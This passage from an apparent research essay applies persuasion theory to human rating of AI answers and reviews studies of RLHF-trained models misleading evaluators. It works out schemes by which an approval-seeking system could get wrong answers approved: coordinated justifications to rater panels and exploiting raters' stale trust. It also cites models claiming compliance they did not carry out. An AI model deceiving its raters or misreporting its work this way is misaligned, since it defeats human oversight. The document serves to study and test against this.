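- The sender pays for the evidence it supplies, at a rate κ times the variance of the beliefs that its signal produces.
- Receivers can buy only a perfect check, and each has a private cost drawn evenly from 0 to 1/*r*, so a higher *r* means cheaper checks.
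- All receivers see the same signal, although their thresholds may differ.

Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that cheaper checks can leave every type of receiver worse informed and worse off when thresholds are packed closely around 50%. This requires κ to lie between 2 and 4(1 − *p*), and *r* to start between 4*p* and 4 − κ and then rise to 2 or just below. The running example allows a κ of 2.2 and a rise in *r* from 1.5 to 2. The table applies their limiting formulas to these values, counting a wrong verdict as a loss of 1.

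| | Checks cost up to 0.67 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 45% | 60% |
| Wrong and approved | 7.5% | 0 |
| Correct but rejected | 0 | 12% |
| Spending on checks, per answer | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Total loss, per answer | 0.19 | 0.21 |

When checks are expensive, the sender exposes 40 of the 70 wrong answers, and receivers believe each of the remaining 60 answers has a 50% chance of being correct. They check 45 of those and approve the other 15 without checking them. When checks become cheaper, paying for evidence is no longer worthwhile for the sender, who supplies none. Receivers then check 60 answers and reject the other 40 without checking them, including 12 correct ones.

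The harm therefore comes entirely from rejected correct answers, while wrong approvals fall to zero. The harm also depends on a large penalty to the sender for providing evidence. If all thresholds are 50% and κ is below 2, easier checks make the sender's signal at least as informative as before. An AI system would face such a penalty only if its training imposed one, for instance by penalizing long justifications.

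### Pooling checks

Several raters can be enough when one rater's check is too weak. If two raters each independently catch half of the wrong answers, and either can veto an answer, together they catch 75%. This is above the 57% needed in the running example, so the ceiling on *W* falls to 17.5%. With three raters it falls to about 9%. But if all the raters miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing.

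Raters may also check less when they can rely on each other. Lukyanov and Safaryan let each receiver's finding reach the others with some probability. Suppose there are two receivers with thresholds close to 50%, the prior is 30%, *r* is 2, and the sender reveals nothing. Working alone, each checks, and so learns the truth, 60% of the time. If they share every finding, each checks only 37.5% of the time and learns the truth 61% of the time. Sharing leaves them better off because they put less effort into checking, but they are hardly better informed.

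### Panels that read the same justification

Consider now a panel of *n* raters that accepts an answer when at least *k* of them approve it. If they all read the same justification, share a prior and a threshold, and have no private checks, they always hold the same belief and vote the same way. The voting rule then makes no difference, and *W* is the same as for one rater. (If their thresholds differ, the *k*th lowest decides.)

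This changes when answers can be wrong in more than one way. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a politician who designs a public test of a policy and needs *k* votes to pass it. They show that the politician can exploit disagreement among voters by designing the test so that different results persuade different winning coalitions.

The following example, which is not from the paper, applies this to ratings. Of 100 answers, 30 are correct, 35 contain a factual error and 35 contain a reasoning error. Three raters each gain 1 from accepting a correct answer. Ann loses 3 from accepting a factual error but only 1/3 from accepting a reasoning error. Ben loses 1/3 from a factual error and 3 from a reasoning error. Cleo loses only 0.1 from either.

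Under majority rule, the system can get all 100 answers accepted. It splits them into two groups of 50, each with 15 correct answers. One group contains all the factual errors and the other contains all the reasoning errors. The raters can learn from the justifications only which group an answer belongs to. Ben and Cleo approve the group with factual errors, and Ann and Cleo approve the group with reasoning errors. Every approval is rational, yet Ann and Ben would both have been much better off if the panel had rejected everything. If acceptance required all three votes, the system could get at most 18 wrong answers accepted, nine of each kind.

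Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a majority of voters never gains from the politician's test, and loses whenever the politician has to target different coalitions. Under unanimity, nobody loses. They also find that if voters rank the states in the same order and would agree on the decision once they knew the facts, every voter likes unanimity at least as much as any other rule.

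Voters could instead promise to reject any proposal without a fully informative test, but this would be harder to enforce than a voting rule. Alonso and Câmara doubt that such a promise would hold, because a majority would want to break it when a test was good but not perfect.

### Panels that read separate justifications

A system can do more if each rater sees a different justification. Suppose again that answers are simply correct or wrong, and that each rater approves when her own justification makes the answer at least *t* likely to be correct. By the usual count, each rater approves wrong answers in at most *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* of all cases. Across the panel, that makes at most *n* times as many wrong votes. Each wrong answer needs only *k* of them to be accepted, so

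*W* ≤ (*n*/*k*) × *p*(1 − *t*)/*t*,

capped at 1 − *p*. The system reaches this limit by showing all the raters a clean derivation for every correct answer, and showing exactly *k* of them a clean derivation for each wrong answer that it wants accepted.

With two of three votes required, *W* rises from 30% to 45% in the running example. The system picks 45 wrong answers and shows clean derivations for 15 of them to raters 1 and 2, for another 15 to raters 1 and 3, and for the last 15 to raters 2 and 3. Each rater sees 60 clean derivations, half of them for correct answers, and so judges 70 of the 100 answers correctly. The panel accepts 75 answers and judges only 55 of the 100 correctly. Majority voting usually improves on individual judgment because raters make different mistakes, but here the system arranges those mistakes so that each of the 45 wrong answers gets exactly the two votes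 it needs.

| Votes required | *W*, coordinated justifications | *W*, independent justifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 70% | 57% |
| 2 of 3 | 45% | 28% |
| 3 of 3 | 30% | 6% |

Requiring unanimity removes the increase completely, as would keeping the two-of-three rule and raising each rater's threshold from 50% to 60%. The last column assumes that the system draws each rater's justification independently, given whether the answer is correct. Under this assumption, the system can't spread the wrong votes efficiently, and a majority does slightly better than a single rater. Using a fresh copy of the system for each rater might not make the justifications independent, though, because some errors are easier to disguise than others and may fool several raters at once.

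*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies this kind of setting, in which a sender uses private messages to persuade members of a group to adopt a product, and no member's payoff depends on what the others do. It characterizes the sender's best messages when each extra adopter is worth more to the sender than the last, and when each is worth less and only the number of adopters matters. Raters fit this model if their employer scores each of them only on their own verdicts and they don't compare what they have read.

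If the raters do compare evidence, the two-of-three scheme fails because every wrong answer comes with at least one visible gap, so the raters would reject every wrong answer. To get any approved, the system would have to persuade all the raters with the same evidence, and the ceiling would return to 30%.

### Raters who consider when their vote matters

Raters who care about the panel's decision may reason differently. A vote changes the outcome only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others approve. In the two-of-three scheme, all three raters approve the correct answers, so no single vote matters. Only two approve each accepted wrong answer, so both of those votes are decisive. A rater who realized that her approval matters only when the answer is wrong would reject the answer.

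The system can turn this reasoning to its advantage, even though it looks like a protection. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, show that under any rule short of unanimity, a sender who can coordinate its private messages can get the proposal accepted every time. If everyone expects everyone else to approve, no single vote changes the outcome, so nobody has a reason to reject. They add that a small change to the messages makes voters strictly prefer to follow a recommendation to approve.

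We can construct such a scheme for 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct. The system recommends approval to all three raters for all 700 wrong answers and for 270 correct ones. For the other 30 correct answers, it recommends approval to only two raters, using each pair ten times. A rater who gets this recommendation knows that her vote matters only in those 30 cases, where the answer is always correct, so she approves. The panel accepts all 1,000 answers, and *W* is 70%.

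Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, also find that every voter supports the proposal in the sender's best equilibrium, which they call unappealing. This equilibrium depends on each rater trusting the others to follow their recommendations. Bardhi and Guo mention work by Chan and colleagues (2017), who consider only designs that rely on minimal winning coalitions. The voters in that work agree when fully informed but have different thresholds. If exactly *k* raters approve each accepted answer, each of their votes is decisive. With equal thresholds, at least a fraction *t* of accepted answers must then be correct, by the same counting argument as before, so the ceiling on *W* is again 30%.

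Unanimity also keeps the ceiling at 30% for raters who reason this way. Bardhi and Guo show that private and public messages work equally well for the sender under this rule. When all voters want the same thing once they know the facts, the sender does only as well as it would with the most demanding voter alone.

But such reasoning does remove the benefit of independent justifications. The system can show each of three raters a clean derivation for 75% of wrong answers, drawn independently for each rater. Seeing a clean derivation makes a rater only 36% confident that the answer is correct. But she knows that her vote matters only if both of the others approve, and in that case the answer is 50% likely to be correct. She therefore approves, and *W* is 30% instead of 6%. Raters have no reason to think this way if their employer scores them on their own verdicts rather than the panel's.

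Bardhi and Guo also consider voters who each care about a different aspect of a project, such as regulators with separate responsibilities. If the evidence shown to each voter can depend only on her own aspect, the sender can no longer guarantee acceptance under a non-unanimous rule, and the voters are better off. For a panel of raters, this would mean giving one person the factual claims and another the code, each with a justification that covers only that person's part of the answer.

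## Deciding whether the bound applies to a trained AI system

The ceiling on wrong approvals can apply to a trained AI system even if the system cannot reach it. The ceiling holds for calibrated raters whether or not the system can commit to its signal, as the counting argument showed.

To reach the ceiling, a system has to commit to a policy and follow it even when departing from it would win an approval. In the running example, the system has to leave a visible gap in the derivations of 40 wrong answers, although a clean derivation would win approval for any one of them.

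### Approval without commitment

The standard model of communication without commitment is cheap talk, in which the sender learns the state first and can then send any message without directly affecting its payoff. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who care only about the receiver's action, as an approval-seeking system does. Every message such a sender uses must give it the same payoff, because it would never send one that gave it less.

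This rules out persuasion when *p* is below *t*. If the rater approved only answers with clean derivations, the system would attach one to every answer and lose her trust, as in the earlier example. She also couldn't approve both kinds of justification equally often, because she would have to be at least 50% confident after seeing each of them, and her beliefs must average 30%. She therefore rejects every answer.

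Lipnowski and Ravid also show graphically that the sender's best cheap-talk payoff is the height of the quasiconcave envelope, the smallest function on or above the payoff graph that never falls and then rises again. The approval payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at *t* and never falls, so it is its own envelope. At a prior of 30%, the envelope's height is 0 and the concave closure's height is 60%, and the difference between them is the value of commitment.

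Cheap talk works better when the rater has more than one answer to choose from, as in the comparisons annotators commonly make. In one of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a seller who wants to sell any one of several products can credibly tell the buyer which is best. The following version for ratings is not from their paper. Suppose a system offers two candidate answers to each of 100 questions. Only the first is correct in 30 cases, only the second in another 30, and neither in the remaining 40. The rater can approve one candidate or reject both, and the system earns the same reward whichever she approves.

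Without advice she rejects both, because each is only 30% likely to be correct. But suppose the system names the correct candidate when there is one and picks at random when there isn't. The named candidate is then correct 60% of the time, so she always approves it, including the 40% of the time when it is wrong. The system gains nothing by naming the other candidate, so it needs no commitment.

If a sender gains more from one option, its recommendation of that option is less believable. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank that earns 2 if a lawmaker passes its favorite reform, 1 if he passes the other, and 0 if he passes neither. Exactly one reform is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker needs 75% confidence to act. In the best equilibrium, the think tank recommends its favorite whenever it is good and a third of the time when it isn't. The lawmaker is then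 75% sure that a recommended favorite is good, and he follows that recommendation half the time. Both recommendations earn the think tank 1 on average, so it gains nothing by switching from one to the other. If it could commit in advance to a rule for making recommendations, it could earn 1.67 on average.

### When the system follows its rule most of the time

A system might be only partly committed to the rule that raters know, usually following it but sometimes departing from it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* with a sender who commissions a report from an institution it partly controls. With probability χ, the receiver sees the report that the announced rule produces. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and picks the message itself. The receiver knows χ but can't tell which of the two happened.

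When the system is free to pick, it always attaches a clean derivation. Out of every 100 answers, its departures therefore put clean derivations on 70 × (1 − χ) wrong ones. All 30 correct answers carry clean derivations too, so the rater approves only if the wrong answers among them number no more than 30:

70 × (1 − χ) ≤ 30, or χ ≥ 4/7.

| Rule followed, χ | Wrong answers with clean derivations because of departures | Because of the rule | Approved | Wrong and approved |
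|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 14 | 16 | 60% | 30% |
| 57% | 30 | 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As χ falls, the system can keep all its approvals by announcing a more honest rule. When χ reaches 57%, the rule is completely honest, and all 30 wrong approvals come from departures from it. If χ falls further, the rater is less than 50% confident in a clean derivation even under an honest rule, and approvals drop from 60% to zero.

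For any *p* below *t*, the same count shows that the system can depart from its rule in at most a share *b* of cases, where *b* = odds(*p*)/odds(*t*) is the false-approval rate. A stricter threshold therefore requires the system to follow its rule more often. With 30% of answers correct and a threshold of 90%, it has to follow the rule at least 95% of the time. With 45% correct and a threshold of 50%, it has to follow the rule at least 18% of the time.

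Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender benefits from commitment. It rarely happens at full credibility, so small imperfections in credibility usually do not harm the sender.

The rater in this example judges 70% of answers correctly at any credibility χ, but lower credibility can help a receiver who has more than two options. In one of the paper's examples, a firm reads a central bank's report and then chooses between a large investment, a small one and none. When the bank is fully credible, the firm expects a profit of 0.25, the same as with no report. At a credibility of two-thirds, the country's leader has to commission a fully revealing report to keep the firm's trust, and the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. If credibility falls any further, the report becomes useless. A rater who can award partial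 credit might also benefit from lower credibility.

### The case that fixed weights are a commitment

A deployed model has fixed weights, the numbers that control its behaviour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats releasing a version of a language model as a commitment. The weights determine how often each kind of justification accompanies correct and wrong answers, and the model can't adopt a new rule when it gets an answer wrong. The model is like a school in one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples that knows how able its students are but sticks to a coarse grading policy.

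Kamenica and Gentzkow's other examples include the prosecutor, who must report what he finds, and medical researchers, who must register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. In these cases, the receiver can find out what the sender has committed to. Raters learn nothing about the signal from the fact that a model's weights are fixed. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a user observes a model's rule only indirectly, through the product she is using and its past answers to her and others. Even if the weights were published, a rater would need a sample of answers that someone had checked to learn how often clean derivations accompany wrong answers.

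Verifiable evidence can also lead to the same result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the receiver knows which investigation the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports, letting the sender conceal some or all of its findings doesn't change the set of equilibrium outcomes. A coding system that ran a known set of tests and could show only genuine logs would fit this description, but a system that writes a persuasive argument from scratch would not.

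The argument from fixed weights also has a gap. Commitment helps a sender because it chooses its rule knowing how the receiver will react. A model that attaches clean derivations to every answer has fixed weights too, yet informed raters would reject all its answers. The argument therefore depends on whether the process that selected the weights took the raters' reaction into account.

### Training against raters who haven't adjusted

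In RLHF, raters give their judgments before reinforcement learning changes the system's signal, whereas in the persuasion model the sender settles on a signal before the receiver responds.

The order matters because each wrong answer earns more reward with a clean derivation than with a visible gap. Attaching a clean derivation to a wrong answer also makes clean derivations less trustworthy for every other answer, but the reward for that answer doesn't reflect this. Suppose an early version of the system is honest, and developers then train it on the raters' approvals. Nothing in the reward would stop training from raising the share of wrong answers with clean derivations past 3/7.

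| Batch of 100 answers | Clean derivations | Approved | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest early version | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After training, before raters adjust | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| After raters adjust | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the second batch, *W* is 70%, more than twice the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't apply there because the raters still trust clean derivations as much as they did before training. *W* averages 23% over all three batches, which is below the ceiling, so the average alone doesn't show that the second batch exceeded it.

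Raters can even be calibrated over a whole period while being badly wrong at the end of it. Suppose the honest version writes the first 4/7 of the answers and the trained version writes the last 3/7. Raters who approve every clean derivation approve equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so their 50% standard holds on average. The split is the same as in the partial-credibility example because here too some answers, those from the trained version, depart from the rule that raters know, and raters can't tell which ones.

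Repeated rounds of training could bring a system closer to the commitment outcome. If developers compared versions by their total approvals after raters had adjusted, they would select a version that used clean derivations more sparingly. Lipnowski and Ravid cite a similar result by Best and Quigley, in which a patient sender faces a series of short-lived receivers and well-chosen mediation restores the commitment outcome. But rewarding each answer separately doesn't create an incentive to use clean derivations sparingly, however many rounds there are.

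### Raters who learn from a record

Raters can learn the signal from past answers whose correctness is known. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025, preliminary draft) models a receiver who doesn't know the sender's rule. She has a record of *K* earlier cases, each pairing a message with the true state, and uses it to estimate how far to trust each message. If a message isn't in her record, she acts on her prior. The sender still commits to a rule, but privately, and that rule generates the record.

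The sender's payoff and best rule provably approach Kamenica and Gentzkow's as the record grows. But the exact Kamenica–Gentzkow rule does badly. Under it, clean derivations are correct exactly half of the time, so in about half of large records they will, by chance, be correct less than half of the time. A rater with such a record rejects everything. The sender therefore does better by attaching fewer clean derivations to wrong answers, to leave a margin of safety.

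The next table applies Sood and Best's payoff formula to the running example. The numbers are not in their paper, and the rows for 20, 100 and 1,000 use a normal approximation. All percentages are averages over the records a rater might have.

| Checked answers in the record, *K* | Wrong answers with clean derivations | Approved | Wrong and approved, *W* | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 51% | 36% | 50% |
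| 20 | 24% | 40% | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 28% | 47% | 18% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 54% | 25% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 43% | 60% | 30% | 70% |

With only two checked answers, *W* exceeds the ceiling. The rater approves clean derivations if at least one of the two checked answers is correct, which happens 51% of the time. The system can't affect that chance, so it attaches clean derivations to everything. The rater then does worse than if she rejected every answer without reading it.

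Of these record sizes, 20 is the best for the rater. A longer record makes her estimate more reliable, so the system can bring her closer to indifference without much risk of losing her trust. Sood and Best prove that some finite record is always best for the receiver in this kind of problem. This result depends on the system adapting to the length of the record. If the system's rule stays the same, more data always helps her, so it would be a mistake to discard checked answers because of this result.

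Sood and Best's results still hold if some labels in the record are wrong, as long as correct and wrong answers produce different patterns of labels. Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time and labels 62% of clean derivations as correct. A rater who knows the checker's error rate can work out that 70% of clean derivations are actually correct.

An outdated record is more dangerous than a noisy one. If all the checked answers come from the honest early version of the system, every clean derivation among them is correct. A thousand such answers would make the rater more confident that clean derivations are always correct, which is no longer true.

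### Does feedback training produce an optimal signal?

Shin (2026) claims in *The Compliance Gap* that training on human feedback shapes a model's text into a persuasion-optimal signal. The paper's experiments test whether models follow instructions about how to do a task. In one, Shin told six models from 2024 and 2025 to check 50 files and to open each file individually. When Shin did not emphasize this rule further, the models agreed to it in at least 90% of sessions but followed it in none of 60.

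This is evidence that a model's words can differ from its actions, but not that its signal is optimal. Shin argues by analogy that reward depends on text and rises when users believe it, but doesn't derive the signal that training would produce. As the training example showed, maximizing reward against fixed raters leads a model to use clean derivations indiscriminately, while the optimal signal uses them selectively.

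The results don't fit the optimal signal either. If a model never follows the instruction, the prior probability that its promise is true is zero. Then *p*/*t* is also zero, so no signal could persuade a calibrated user to believe the promise. In another test, nine people judged from the text alone whether models had complied. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 compliant sessions, whereas an optimal signal would have convinced them of all 15. Shin also attributes the same result to cheap talk that has become pure noise, which is a different theory with different predictions.

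In Shin's experiments, models followed an instruction to write down a reason for each decision, which a rater can read, 97% of the time. They followed an instruction to mask private data before analyzing it only 4% of the time. We would expect this difference if training rewards only what raters can see, but Shin did not vary the training rewards to test that explanation.

### When the system also determines correctness

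So far *p* has been fixed, but a system produces its answers as well as its justifications. If finding correct answers takes effort, a generous justification rule can remove the incentive to find them.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) adds effort to an example with the same numbers as the courtroom example. A school sets a grading policy, and a student then decides whether to work. Working lowers his payoff by 0.2 but gives him a 30% chance of becoming skilled, and he has no chance without it. An employer sees the grade but not the effort, and hires him if he is at least 50% likely to be skilled. The school and the student each gain 1 if he is hired.

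Let *x* be the chance that an unskilled student gets a good grade. A student who works is hired with probability 0.3 + 0.7*x*, and one who doesn't with probability *x*. Working therefore raises his chance of a job by 0.3 × (1 − *x*), which makes up for the effort of working (0.2) only if *x* is at most 1/3. This limit is stricter than the 3/7 the employer would tolerate.

An AI system both works out the answer and writes the justification. If training penalizes the computation it uses, and its justification rule is already in place, the same limit applies. The system then gets 53% of its answers approved instead of 60%, and *W* falls from 30% to 23%. The rater is 56% confident in the answers she approves, so she gains from reading the justifications, and 77% of her verdicts are right. With a penalty of 0.1, the limit on *x* would be 2/3, and the usual ceiling would apply.

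Incentives also change if raters can see how accurate the system is. When its accuracy *p* is below the approval threshold *t*, a system that reaches the ceiling gets 1/*t* extra approvals for each additional correct answer, or two at a threshold of 50%. Once *p* reaches *t*, the system can get every answer approved, so further accuracy gains it nothing. If improving accuracy takes effort, an approval-seeking system has no reason to improve beyond that point. At a 50% threshold, half of its answers would then be wrong and approved. Boleslavsky and Kim find more generally that letting the receiver observe effort has mixed effects. In one of their examples, it reduces both the effort and the information the receiver gets.

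Training can also lower *p* if it makes the system favor answers that are easy to defend over correct ones. The ceiling still holds at the new *p*, but raters who expect the old accuracy have a mistaken prior and can approve more wrong answers.

### More than one system

Collina and colleagues show that competition can keep AI systems honest when a rater consults several of them, even if none shares the rater's goals. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs comes close to the rater's own payoff. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models whose payoffs each favor one company's drugs but otherwise increase with the quality of treatment. Averaging the payoffs cancels out the biases and leaves the shared reward for good treatment. If any one model could tell the doctor the best treatment, she does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would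 with a perfectly aligned model.

Systems trained only for approval don't meet this condition. Their payoffs, and any average of those payoffs, depend on the rater's verdict but not on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the rater scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. When she approves an answer, her score is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, but the average is the same in both cases, so it must differ from her score by at least 0.5 in one of them. Collina and colleagues guarantee that she loses at most twice this error, which is at least 1 here. She can't lose more than 1 anyway, so the guarantee gives her no protection.

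Adding a second approval-seeker may not help. Suppose two systems each write a justification for the same answers, and both attach clean derivations to the same 60 answers. A calibrated rater would approve no more than 60%, so neither system can gain by changing its rule, and *W* stays at 30%.

A critic that earns reward when the rater rejects an answer can hold approvals to 30%, provided it can identify and expose every wrong answer. The approval-seeker can secure the same 30% by proving every correct answer, so neither side can do better in equilibrium. Collina and colleagues' condition still fails because the critic's payoff also ignores correctness, but that condition is sufficient for good outcomes, not necessary. This arrangement resembles AI debate, a proposal in which two systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner.

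### A checklist for applying the bound

1. Have experts check a random sample of the answers that raters approved, all from the version now in use. If fewer than a fraction *t* are correct, don't use *p*(1 − *t*)/*t*. The only safe limit on *W* is then 1 − *p*.
2. Measure *p* for the same version on the same kinds of question, and repeat both measurements after every training run. Don't average across versions.
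3. Find out whether raters see checked answers, how many they see, and which version wrote them.
4. Use the ceiling as a worst case for calibrated raters. Treat it as a forecast only if raters know how the system justifies its answers and training takes their reaction into account.
5. Estimate how often the system departs from the rule that raters know. If the share exceeds *b*, expect informed raters to reject everything and uninformed ones to approve more wrong answers than the ceiling allows.
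6. If raters consult several systems, find out what earns each one reward. Don't lower the ceiling because a second approval-seeker agrees with the first.

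## Testing the bound against rating data

The ceilings in the earlier sections follow by counting if at least a fraction *t* of the answers a rater approves are correct. Testing whether real raters meet this condition requires rating data with a random sample of answers from one system, the rater's verdict on each, and a gold label, meaning a reliable judgment of whether the answer was correct.

### Three tests

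The simplest test directly checks the condition that at least a fraction *t* of approved answers are correct. This needs gold labels only for the approved answers.

A second test checks whether the false-approval rate *b* is at most odds(*p*)/odds(*t*). It is useful for published studies, which may report a system's accuracy and how often raters approved wrong answers, but not how often they approved correct ones.

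The third test applies at a threshold of 50% and needs only *p* and the rater's overall error rate, which should be no higher than the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. To see why, write *C* for the share of all answers that are both correct and approved. Her errors are the wrong answers she approves and the correct ones she rejects, *W* + (*p* − *C*). If at least half of her approvals are correct, *W* is at most *C*, so her errors are at most *p*. If at most half of her rejections are correct answers, *p* − *C* is at most 1 − *p* − *W*, so her errors are at most 1 − *p*. In other words, she does at least as well as someone who gives every answer the same verdict. (At other thresholds, count each wrong approval as *k* = odds(*t*) errors. The total should then be at most the smaller of *p* and *k*(1 − *p*).)

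The table applies all three tests to 100 answers from the running example, for three invented raters.

| Correct answers approved (of 30) | Wrong answers approved (of 70) | Approvals that are correct (at least 50%) | *b* (at most 43%) | Errors (at most 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 43% | 30% |
| 20 | 28 | 42%, fails | 40% | 38%, fails |
| 30 | 40 | 43%, fails | 57%, fails | 40%, fails |

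The rater in the first row faces an optimally persuasive system and reaches every limit exactly. The rater in the second row passes the test on *b* even though most of the answers she approves are wrong, because the ceiling on *b* assumes that she approves every correct answer, and she rejects a third of them. A rater who fails the test on *b* therefore always fails the first test too, but the reverse isn't true.

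The error test can also fail for a reason unrelated to persuasion. If 80% of answers are correct and a rater rejects 30 correct ones in 100, her error rate is above the 20% limit even if she never approves a wrong answer. Only an error rate above *p* shows that she approves too freely.

All three tests are much weaker when *p* is above *t*. If 80% of answers are correct and the threshold is 50%, a rater who approves every answer without reading it passes all three. A useful test therefore needs questions hard enough to bring *p* well below *t*. Raters should also know roughly how hard the questions are, because otherwise the test may only detect a mistaken prior.

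Testing the bound also requires a value for *t*, which can come from a guideline or from what raters earn for each kind of verdict. If neither is available, the first test can be reversed, using the share of a rater's approvals that are correct to set *t*. For example, if 70% of her approvals are correct, the data support using any *t* up to 70% in the formula for *W*, whatever her own threshold is.

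### Sampling error and bad labels

As with the records that raters learn from, the share of correct answers in a sample of approvals can fall below *t* by chance. A shortfall counts as a failure only if chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose that *t* is 50% and experts check 100 approved answers. A rater exactly at the limit would have 41 or fewer correct approvals about 4% of the time, so 41 is a reasonable cutoff. But this sample is too small to detect moderate failures reliably. If only 45% of a rater's approvals were correct, the test would detect it about a quarter of the time. With a cutoff that has a similar false-alarm rate, the test would detect it 64% of the time with 400 checked approvals and 93% of the time with 1,000.

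The test on *b* has a further source of error because the ceiling on *b* depends on an estimate of *p*. If half of 250 answers are correct, the 95% range for *p* is about 44% to 56%. At a threshold of 50%, the ceiling could be from 78% to 100%.

These figures treat every verdict as independent, but a rater makes similar mistakes on many answers, and one misleading question can fool many raters. Analysts can account for this by resampling whole raters and whole questions when they estimate the margin of error.

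Errors in the gold labels matter most at strict thresholds. Suppose the labels are wrong 5% of the time, for correct and wrong answers alike. If 90% of a rater's approvals are correct, only 86% will be labeled as correct, and she will seem to fail a 90% standard that she meets. If 50% of her approvals are correct, the label errors cancel out.

### What a failed test means

No data can refute the bound itself, because it is arithmetic. A failed test shows that its condition is false for these raters.

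The failure occurs either because the rater approves at a lower confidence than the analyst assumed or because her confidence doesn't match the facts. The second case includes the mistaken priors, misread justifications and outdated trust described earlier.

Asking raters for a probability along with each verdict can show whether they approve wrong answers because their threshold is low or because their beliefs are inaccurate. If a rater approves answers she thinks are 40% likely to be correct, and 40% of them are correct, her beliefs are accurate and her threshold is low. If she thinks answers are 80% likely to be correct and only 45% are, her beliefs are inaccurate. Payment for these probabilities should follow a proper scoring rule, so that raters expect to earn the most by reporting what they actually believe.

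### An early study with small models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected much of the data that the tests require. Their models had 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the study's design shows what a test of the bound involves.

The study had human evaluators judge a model's work on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. With the passage in front of them, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes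 to judge it. They could write their own tests and run the code. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on answers from before and after RLHF. For question answering, they trained one version with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's evaluations of arguments, and another with a general reward model built on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

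| | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluator errors, before and after | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

We can calculate how much of the rise in approval came from wrong answers. Approvals are *C* + *W* and errors are *W* + *p* − *C*, so adding the two and subtracting *p* gives 2*W*. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4, while Wen and colleagues report that correctness (*p*) fell by 1.8. Approvals of wrong answers (*W*) therefore rose by 9.3 points, and approvals of correct answers (*C*) by only 0.1.

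The evaluators were still careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which pushed evaluators towards testing instead of following the logic. As described earlier, a check offers little protection when training favors the errors it misses.

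Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

### Whether the evaluators broke the bound

On question answering, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Both kinds of error cost them the same amount, so the threshold was 50%.

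In the programming task, evaluators chose between "correct" and "wrong" at 75% or 100% confidence, or said they were unsure. An accurate verdict paid $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, an inaccurate one paid $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" paid $2. Someone who believed a program was correct with probability μ could expect 1 + 8μ dollars from calling it correct at 100% confidence and 2 + 2μ from doing so at 75%. The 100% option pays more on average whenever μ is above 1/6. An evaluator who cared only about money would therefore always claim 100% confidence, and would switch from "wrong" to "correct" when μ reached 50%.

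At this threshold, the ceiling on *b* is odds(*p*), so a false-approval rate *b* exceeds it if correctness *p* is below *b*/(1 + *b*). The three trained models exceed the ceiling if their correctness is below 39% with the task-specific reward, 41% with the general reward and 32% in programming.

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) put correctness under the general reward at about 52% before training and 50% after. They measured about 35% correctness for the initial programming model, similar to Wen and colleagues' own figure. Training barely changed correctness in any of the three cases, so the final false-approval rates all appear to be within the bound, though the programming rate is close to it.

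But the mix of answers that evaluators saw was different. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both models got right or both got wrong, balanced between the two kinds. On the other 50, one model was right and the other wrong. In both tasks, about half of the answers were therefore correct. With *p* and *t* both at 50%, the ceiling on *b* is 100%, so no false-approval rate could exceed it. The study could show that training made wrong answers more persuasive, but because of its sampling it had almost no power to test the ceiling on *b*.

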